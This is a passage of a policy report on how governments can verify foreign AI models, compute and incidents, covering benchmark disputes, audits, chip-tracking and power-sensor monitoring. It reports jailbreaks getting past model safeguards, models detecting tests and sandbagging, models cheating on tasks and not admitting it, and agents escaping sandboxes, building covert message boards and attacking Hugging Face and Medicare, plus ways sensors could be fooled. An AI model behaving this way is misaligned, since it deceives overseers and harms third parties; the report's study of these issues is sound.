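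Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI disagreed, mainly because of its own private benchmark, in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on this and Opus 4.8 scored 61 per cent. The gap was narrower on a public coding benchmark, where GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 87 per cent. Private questions are better evidence of general ability because a developer can't train on them, deliberately or by accident, but the developer also can't check them for mistakes.

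CAISI also found that whether GLM-5.2 refuses to help with hacking depends on how the request is phrased. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers added a published jailbreak (wording designed to get around refusals). But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks to build working attacks on software without any malicious framing. A government could truthfully cite the first result as evidence of safety and leave out the second.

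Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but didn't work against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but others can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the attacks. Even a model that resisted every such attack would offer limited protection once its weights were public, because users can retrain it to stop refusing. CAISI therefore treats its own safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

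#### How evaluators disagree about the same model

Several institutes have measured these models with ExploitBench, a public benchmark based on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model writes attack code for each flaw, software runs the code, and the model scores up to 16 points depending on how much control the attack gains.

When Japan's AI Safety Institute first ran GLM-5.3 through the benchmark, the model averaged only 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute's staff checked the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never submitted any code for scoring. They changed three settings, which controlled how the test software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it and whether the software explicitly requested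 reasoning. GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34 points, and GLM-5.2 rose to 3.37.

If the institute had published the first number, other governments might have concluded that GLM-5.3 was nearly harmless. As it was, the institute took four weeks to overturn its earlier assessment. On 2 October, after testing GLM-5.2, it had reported that open-weight models with advanced attack skills were not yet widespread. Z.ai had already released GLM-5.3 by then, and the institute published its new results on 30 October.

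The British and American institutes used the same benchmark when they jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The table below gives all these scores as percentages of the maximum.

| Model | Japan's institute | CAISI | UK AISI / CAISI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5, then 21.0 | 21.4 | 24 | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.8, then 52.1 | about 61 | – | about 54 |
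| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.6 | 38.1 | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | – | 32 | – |

Part of the disagreement over GLM-5.3 arises because CAISI counted the model's best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute generally gave it one. A model that succeeds in 20 per cent of independent attempts will succeed at least once in three attempts about 49 per cent of the time. Neither method is wrong, since a single attempt is closer to what a casual user would get, while a determined attacker would try repeatedly.

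After the Japanese institute corrected its settings, its results ranked GLM-5.3, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 in the same order as CAISI's. Z.ai's own figure for GLM-5.3 is between those of the two institutes, so their results support the developer's claim. The Japanese run cost an estimated 679 dollars in usage fees. Even a small state could afford that, but it would also need staff who could spot a faulty setup.

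*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures how many months open-weight models trail the best closed ones. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. This agrees with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's estimate of a four-month lag in cyber skills. On longer attacks against simulated company networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. The institute treats this result as weaker evidence because there were fewer networks than short tasks.

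The two governments' estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, look further apart. UK AISI put it five months behind on the short hacking tasks, while CAISI put it about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Both could be right, because a model can lag less in hacking than in other skills. But a minister who heard only one of the figures wouldn't know whether it covered hacking alone or the model's overall capability.

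None of these tests shows that an attack would work against a real target. ExploitBench runs V8 without a browser's other protections, and the British networks have no defenders. The flaws in ExploitBench are also public, so a model may have seen their solutions in training. A model that fails a test may still have the skill, and the Japanese institute points out that attackers can freely change the tools and instructions they give an open-weight model.

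Outside evaluators also can't tell from a model's weights whether the developer tested the model, who else is using it, or what more capable models the developer hasn't released. Testing the weights may not even show how the same model behaves on the developer's own service. CAISI didn't test GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's service, and it warns that results there could differ, especially for safeguards.

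### Testing a model before its release

Early access lets testers warn others while the developer can still change its plans. This is most valuable for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected partners tested the model, and acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or modified the model afterwards.

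Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary assessment on 23 July. They gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack once. In ExploitBench it never achieved full control of the target program, whereas the leading models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

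The assessment was less thorough than that of GLM-5.2. Because of how Moonshot's model was hosted, the institutes ran only some of their tests and estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate has wide error margins. The institutes got access early enough for it to be useful, but it was too limited to support broad conclusions.

For closed models, pre-release testing depends on the developer's consent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. The result applies only to the version that the testers received. If a developer releases the weights, anyone can compare the files to check that the tested and released versions match, but with a closed model a foreign government has to rely on the developer's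 assurance that they do.

American evaluators have better access to American models than foreign evaluators do. When CAISI compared the capabilities of GLM-5.2 with those of closed American models, it used versions of the American models without the filters that the public versions have, which gives a better measure of what the models can do. Chinese researchers have to test the public versions, so they can't reproduce CAISI's scores.

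This matters because CAISI, which has since become CAISSI, is not a neutral body. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* states that the center will evaluate both American and "adversary" systems, but also help to ensure American dominance of international standards. Chinese officials could reasonably discount its favourable findings about closed American models, since they can't rerun the tests. They have less excuse to dismiss its findings about GLM-5.2, because Chinese engineers can download the same weights and show any mistakes CAISI made.

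Evaluations by several countries could reduce this problem. The group that began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and NIST lists among its work a set of key practices and open questions about measurement. Agreeing on practices is valuable because three settings can raise a score from 0.61 to 8.34. Only two members took part in the Kimi K3 assessment, though, and they are close allies. Rivals would have more reason to believe a joint test if each ran it separately on the same weights, with agreed settings, and published its logs. More testers would also increase the chance of an accident like the one Britain's institute had in July 2026.

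### Seeing a developer's confidential records

A model's behaviour reveals little about the company that built it. Outsiders need to see internal records and question people to check whether a developer's monitoring works, who can copy its weights and how its staff use unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing", in which independent experts would use secure access to non-public information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. Auditors would look at the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally, because separate model tests can miss risks that arise from how the company works.

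They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak to the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
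- AAL-3 would have auditors take even fewer things for granted. It isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4 would allow auditors to rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

A government that suspects a rival of lying would want AAL-4, since at any lower level the company could still be deceiving the auditors about something important. The proposal can therefore be more useful in the near term to customers, insurers and friendly governments than to adversaries. It would also have little effect on secret state laboratories, because they won't invite private auditors.

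Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to protect secrets during an audit, such as showing sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Foreign governments would then receive the auditors' conclusions without the evidence. The proposals for keeping auditors independent include disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a supervisory body for auditors. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have relevant experience and also an interest in demand for audits growing.

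METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has already done more limited reviews. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, and examined what Anthropic had removed for the public version. METR later considered whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing from the public version that was important to METR's conclusions. Readers who can't see the withheld material can at least learn from such a statement whether it would have changed those conclusions.

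Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to this scrutiny. A developer that allowed none might have worse problems without anyone finding out. Governments that penalise whichever company discloses the most will get fewer disclosures.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every test and still misbehave in use. Neo Research measured this awareness in Chinese and other models, and The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, at nearly 80 per cent. Clement Neo, one of the organisation's founders, argued that Western developers have invested more than Chinese ones in research on the problem. Even if Western developers have invested more, they may not have solved it.

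Passed tests are weaker evidence if the model can recognise them as tests. If a model passes 300 independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time in similar conditions. But if it recognises 80 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 60 provide evidence, and testers can rule out only failure rates above about 5 per cent with the same confidence. If it recognises every test, testers can't put any limit on how often it fails outside them.

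A model that detects a test can't necessarily game it. Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. In one assessment of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the model's attempts to work out the test's purpose were completely wrong in about 70 per cent of the samples, Forkast reports. But Forkast also describes the model as having learned to keep its awareness internal. If so, testers who look for suspicion in its written reasoning will miss some of it. With open weights, researchers can also search a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test, which they can't do through a public chat window.

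Cheating by some models also distorts test results. UK AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 did this in 14.1 per cent of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent. When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and UK AISI found that they described it as wrong less than half the time.

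The private evaluator Irregular found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, also cheated by violating its instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, while a model that recognizes it is being tested can look safer than it is. Evaluators therefore need to read logs of what the model did as well as its final score. If a government publishes scores without logs, others can't check for either problem.

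### Judging a country by one model

Outsiders can't certify a country by evaluating one model, even perfectly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models it tested, though still much more often than the American ones. CAISI also tried to hijack the model by planting instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the published attacks worked, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably more robust against them than other open-weight models. An outsider who tested only GLM-5.2 would therefore overestimate the safeguards on Chinese models in general.

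Models from the same developer can differ widely too. 日本時事新聞 reports that in the Japanese institute's corrected tests, GLM-5.2 never reached the most serious level of attack, but GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released two months later, reached it in 8 of the 41 tasks. The three OpenAI models in the British study cheated at similar rates, less than three percentage points apart, and with 475 runs each, some of that difference could be due to chance. Testers therefore can't assume that one model's results will apply to the developer's other models, although they sometimes do.

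Testing many models at random can still miss serious faults. Suppose a country's developers have released 100 models, five of which have a serious fault, and outsiders pick 20 at random and examine them flawlessly. They will miss all five faulty models about 32 per cent of the time. They would do better to start with the most capable and most widely used models, where a fault could do the most harm, and to test again whenever a developer releases a new version.

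Outsiders also can't choose to test models that a developer or an army runs without announcing them. The main evidence they can gather about those models is the compute needed to train and run them.

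## Checking what a country is training and running

A developer that trains or runs a large AI model needs specialised chips, buildings and electricity. Outsiders can count or estimate all of these, whereas code and data fit on a disk that anyone can copy. The chips also come from very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips use, and that only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

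The size of a training run determines how much hardware a government would have to hide. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice. One chip then performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the run takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 96 days on 30,000 chips. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, those chips would draw about 30 megawatts (MW) throughout the run.

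Proposals to ban large training runs set the limit between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. A run of 10²⁷ would occupy 30,000 chips for more than two and a half years, while 1,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ in a month. Outsiders would have a good chance of noticing the larger run but might easily miss the smaller one.

### Measuring a data centre from space

Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, has a large data center campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the campus's computing power for the research group Epoch AI without visiting it. They used satellite images to identify the type, size and number of cooling units at each building, then worked out how much heat the units could remove and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. One of the three zones has nearly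 identical buildings but far fewer cooling towers, so they concluded it probably doesn't house powerful AI chips. The other two zones have four apparently complete buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment.

Three of the four buildings appeared to be running. Some cooling fans left coloured "ghosts" in the images, which happens when they are turning. Epoch AI's record of the site, *Huawei Horinger* (2026), also lists water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside. Epoch AI assumed that about 76 per cent of the racks were in use, the reported figure for the surrounding district. This gives 170 MW for the three buildings.

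To convert power into computing capacity, Cottier and Bye had to assume which chips were inside. They inferred about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 910B chips from Huawei's estimated sales and a four-month delay before installation. Together these have the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The choice of chip matters a lot, because 170 MW would power about 170,000 H100s, twice the central estimate.

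If the whole Horinger site worked on one run of 10²⁶ operations, it would finish in about 36 days, or between 21 and 80 days across the estimate's uncertainty interval. So Horinger could train a large model even if the lowest capacity estimate is right. It has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, or about an eighth if the highest estimate is right. But the images don't show whether Horinger's chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Epoch AI judges that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a country's total capacity is also poor evidence of what it is training.

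National totals are harder to estimate than single sites. The interval for Horinger spans a factor of four, while published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. Their own count of more than 1,000 facilities comes to over 24,000 MW. They attribute the disagreement partly to missing company filings and to sources that are mostly in Chinese. Company disclosures can help. For example, OpenAI published the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI could convert into an estimate of OpenAI's chips.

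### Six layers of verification

Verifiers need more than satellite images to find out what chips are doing. Baker and colleagues say a verifier must establish four things: that declared work happened as declared, that this work met the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that nobody has a large hidden collection of chips. They define large-scale work as work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months.

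A violator needs to get past only one of these checks. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation through three of them but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a careful violator will build one, so the chance of detection is 20 per cent.

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each of which could in principle complete all four checks.

| Layer | What it observes | How evidence reaches the verifier | Main weakness |
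|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Code, data and results on the chip | Records that the chip signs cryptographically | Untrusted suppliers, and flaws that can't be repaired |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Random samples, analysed confidentially | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical signals | Readings, compared with re-runs of declared work | Imprecision |
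| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know and choose to report | Confidential reports and regular meetings | Few or very loyal accomplices |
| Interviews | What staff reveal under questioning | Answers to agreed kinds of question | Staff who lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer systems | Directly, without the other state's consent | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

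Security features in the chips would give the verifier the fullest view. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, and that software could make the chip sign a record of every model it trained and every output it produced. With Confidential Computing, two parties give encrypted data to a program that both have approved, and the program releases only the agreed result. Britain's AI Security Institute has used this in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But such protections have often failed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Engineers usually can't fix hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

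Network taps and sensors are separate from the AI chips, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the chips. A tap records some of the data moving between chips, and analysts check whether that data fits the declared work. With sensors, the verifier first re-runs random pieces of the declared work on trusted computers to confirm that it is genuine. The verifier then uses sensor measurements, such as power draw, to check that the declared work accounts for nearly everything the chips did.

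The larger the site, the more precise this accounting must be. A data centre with 30,000 chips has about 11 million chip-days in a year. If the verifier can account for 90 per cent of them, the remaining 1.1 million are too few for a run of 10²⁶ operations. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same 10 per cent gap leaves 3.65 million chip-days, which is enough for such a run.

The other three layers rely on the difficulty of keeping a large project secret. OpenAI's published list of GPT-4 contributors has 287 names and Google DeepMind's list for Gemini has 1,254, and both probably omit people such as data-centre maintenance staff. A whistleblower programme could show employees some of what their employer has declared and let them meet inspectors regularly in person, so that a meeting wouldn't identify anyone as an informer. The number of potential informers may fall as AI takes over more of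 the engineering.

Each layer also makes the others harder to evade. A state tampering with its chips' security features would need engineers to find a weakness and technicians to exploit it, and any of them might reveal the plan. If three independent layers each had a 60 per cent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would expose it would be about 94 per cent. But the layers may not be independent, since using a small, closely watched team would weaken whistleblower programmes, interviews and human intelligence at once.

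### What states could use now

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues think states could use these layers of verification soonest. They expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. They treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a state can hide a data centre from satellites.

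Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also find that most technical methods aren't ready, but they argue that physical access can often replace them. Inspectors could visit data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They could also check how the chips are connected, because chips training a model together must exchange far more data than chips answering questions in text. Groups of, say, 128 chips with fast internal connections and very slow external ones could still serve customers but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think states could arrange this with minor changes to existing equipment and without inspectors reading any code.

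Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifying many agreements is probably feasible even at short notice, whereas Harack and colleagues think that rules on data-centre computation need a few years of serious effort first. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments are willing to let inspectors in, while Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst, including that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty must cover. Scher and Thiergart's methods might therefore work soon for a commercial data centre whose government wants to cooperate, but checking a military one would have to wait for methods that reveal much less.

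There has been little sign since then that the technology is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model as needing research and development. It gives the same rating to tamper-proof processors that would sit beside AI chips and record what they do.

### Sensor prototypes from 2026

Two experiments have tested whether power measurements can reveal what a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, an AI chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while it trained 17 open-weight models, ran them, or did other work. Their software distinguished training, running and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it hadn't encountered. Training is recognisable partly because the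 chip's power draw changes when it periodically updates the model's weights.

They also disguised training in four ways to make it look like ordinary use. When the software had examples of the other disguises but not the one being tested, it caught at least 99 per cent of the training for three of them, but 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. An additional rule raised that to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. At 69 per cent, a 96-day run would take about ten months, giving whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more time to discover it.

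In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the supply current of an H200 GPU while it ran only its declared work, then set a monitor to raise an alarm whenever later measurements looked different. He therefore didn't need to anticipate how training might be disguised. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which he had hidden training among declared work, usually within about three seconds.

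The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a data centre with 30,000 chips would produce about 3,400 false alarms an hour, though a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms, since a real training run would set off thousands of monitors for weeks.

More seriously, the operator may corrupt the original recording. If it secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording, the monitor can treat training as normal. It may then miss hidden training while raising no alarms on declared work, so the verifier has no sign that anything is wrong. Kimpson found that testing the monitor on known training exposes some of these failures but not all. The verifier could make the recording on its own chips instead, but the pattern would have to carry over to the operator's chips, which neither experiment tested.

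Both experiments used a single H200 and models much smaller than frontier models. Baker and colleagues also think it is not enough to know that a chip is training something, because most rules depend on which model it is training and on what data.

### Checking work without seeing it

A verifier that knew exactly which model a developer was training, and on what data, would know most of the developer's secrets. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) have designed a device to avoid this but haven't built it. It would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and compute a hash of everything that passes. The verifier would keep the hashes, while the data would stay with the operator. A hash is a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. The same data always produce the same hash, any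 change to the data produces a different one, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the data.

Later the verifier picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The operator sends the data to a secure facility, where computers check the data against the hashes and rerun the computation to confirm the results. The verifier learns only whether the data passed. If the operator has misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, checking 3,200 at random will catch at least one false record about 96 per cent of the time.

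Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. Because the cables carry light, a simple glass splitter can send the same signal to both parties, which lets the operator confirm that only hashes reach the verifier. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the data centre unnoticed. It would not directly stop the work itself, so it is less useful against a government that wants to use a model on site.

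The secure facility also has to satisfy both sides. Harack and colleagues propose a "mutually verified data centre", and Baker and colleagues explain how the two sides could divide control of it. The verifier would supply and guard the computers so that it could trust the results, and the operator would control the surrounding building and everything that left it so that its secrets stayed inside. Exact repetition is also difficult because a model can produce slightly different results each time it runs the same calculation.

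### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to check every chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed the sampling scheme that later work builds on. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip in a training run holds an up-to-date piece of it. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of their piece, and inspectors would later examine records from a random sample of chips. Because the snapshots record past work, an operator couldn't escape detection by stopping the run before the inspectors arrived.

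If 1 per cent of a country's chips carry undeclared work, the chance that *n* random checks all miss it is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 299. So 299 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such chip, provided that a check always recognises undeclared work and that the inspectors have a complete register of chips. The same number of checks is enough whether the country has a million chips or ten million.

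Inspectors need more checks when a smaller share of the chips is doing undeclared work. The 30,000 chips in the earlier example are 1 per cent of a stock of 3 million, which requires 299 checks, but only 0.15 per cent of a stock of 20 million, which requires about 2,000. Shavit points out that the number of checks also has to grow as chips become faster and algorithms more efficient, because the same run then needs fewer chips. If each check detects undeclared work only half the time, the stock of 3 million requires 598 checks rather than 299.

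Inspection results can be worthless if chips are missing from the register. If 50,000 of a country's million chips are undeclared, a developer could use them to complete an entire training run of 10²⁶ operations in 58 days, and inspectors could check every declared chip and find nothing. After 299 clean checks, inspectors can conclude that probably less than 1 per cent of the declared chips are doing undeclared work, but they learn nothing about the undeclared chips.

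### Looking for chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that the proposals focus more on monitoring declared facilities than on finding hidden ones. They consider hidden capacity the weakest point because monitoring covers only the chips that states choose to declare.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, but they expect about a million to stay unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, since a million H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in three days.

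Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. In one test, image-recognition software identified every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips uses cooling equipment much like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that deliberate concealment could hide sites with tens of thousands of chips. But their 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

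A single 10,000-chip site would need about 290 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations, but developers can increasingly spread training across several sites. Six sites with 5,000 chips each would match the 30,000 chips in the earlier example if they could exchange data efficiently, and each would be too small for satellites to find reliably.

For this reason, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for buildings. A register could start with new chips, whose few manufacturers can report every sale, and add older ones through declarations and inspections. It would need records from Chinese suppliers as well as Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold about 1.5 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Governments would also have to check one another's records, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would do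 that.

### Why chip records can't show that a model is safe or contained

Even a complete register and perfect sensors would show only how much computation took place and perhaps what kind. A government could prove that every training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations, and one of the resulting models might still help people build weapons. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that rules about the size of training runs may not cover what governments want to prevent.

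Incidents are even harder to check, because an escaped agent needs far fewer chips than a training run. Baker and colleagues doubt that power sensors would catch small-scale use of a model, which could be lost in the margin of error. A sensor that can distinguish training from running a model still can't distinguish an agent breaking into a network from a chatbot helping a customer, because the chip is running a model in both cases. When OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal, a power meter on the company's servers would probably have recorded ordinary use.

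Chip security features and network taps might eventually help with containment. If a developer encrypted a model's weights so that only monitored chips could decrypt them, a verifier could check that no copy was running anywhere else. But the developer would have to set this up before the incident, and it wouldn't work for open-weight models. It also wouldn't reveal what an agent had done to other people's computers before its operators stopped it.

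## How AI failures come to light and who can confirm them

A government usually learns of a failure such as an AI agent breaking into someone else's computers because a person noticed it, since power meters and chip registers won't reveal it. Before the government can inform other countries, the developer has to work out what happened, a regulator has to hear about it, and officials have to decide what to say. A mistake or silence at any stage can make the government's statement late or wrong, or prevent it altogether.

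OpenAI missed early signs of its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the message board. Their repairs happened to wipe it, but OpenAI resumed its tests and the agents built another within days. By 11 July the agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers.

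Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company reported that it had told law enforcement and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, but didn't know which AI model was behind it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI got in touch that day to ask whether the attack had affected it. Four days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

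For several days, the victim knew about the attack but not its source, and OpenAI had the records but hadn't connected them to the attack. If the American government had announced on 17 July that it knew of no American AI system behind the attack, it could have been sincere.

In the Medicare case, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. At least part of the delay was therefore OpenAI's decision, whatever the quality of its monitoring.

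Journalists brought other cases to light. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident OpenAI hadn't disclosed.

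In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers didn't mean they had none. Cases at Google and Meta have since become public, so a government that had cited their clean records in July would have been wrong about both. The remaining developers' silence is no better evidence that they have had no failures.

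### What developers have to report

Researchers tend to define incidents more broadly than legislators do. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines them to include events that could have caused harm as well as events that did. The OECD calls the harmful events incidents and the potentially harmful ones hazards. Its public monitor collects both from news reports, so it misses failures that the press hasn't reported.

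Wei and Heim found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. Several American states have since passed their own.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
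| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", usually involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | New York State authorities |
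| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Illegal content, or users who break the law with the service | None fixed | The competent authorities |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures (2025) | Damage to networks or data above a set severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Sector regulators and police, or the provincial cyberspace office |
| US federal practices (2026) | An agent that breaks its operator's controls, or nearly does | Voluntary; the White House demands "immediate" disclosure | NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA |

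Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Fischer and Presta point out that the attack on Hugging Face arguably led to none of these. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. The code of practice, which is also voluntary, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta did not (Euronews, 2026). OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, though it may not have had to.

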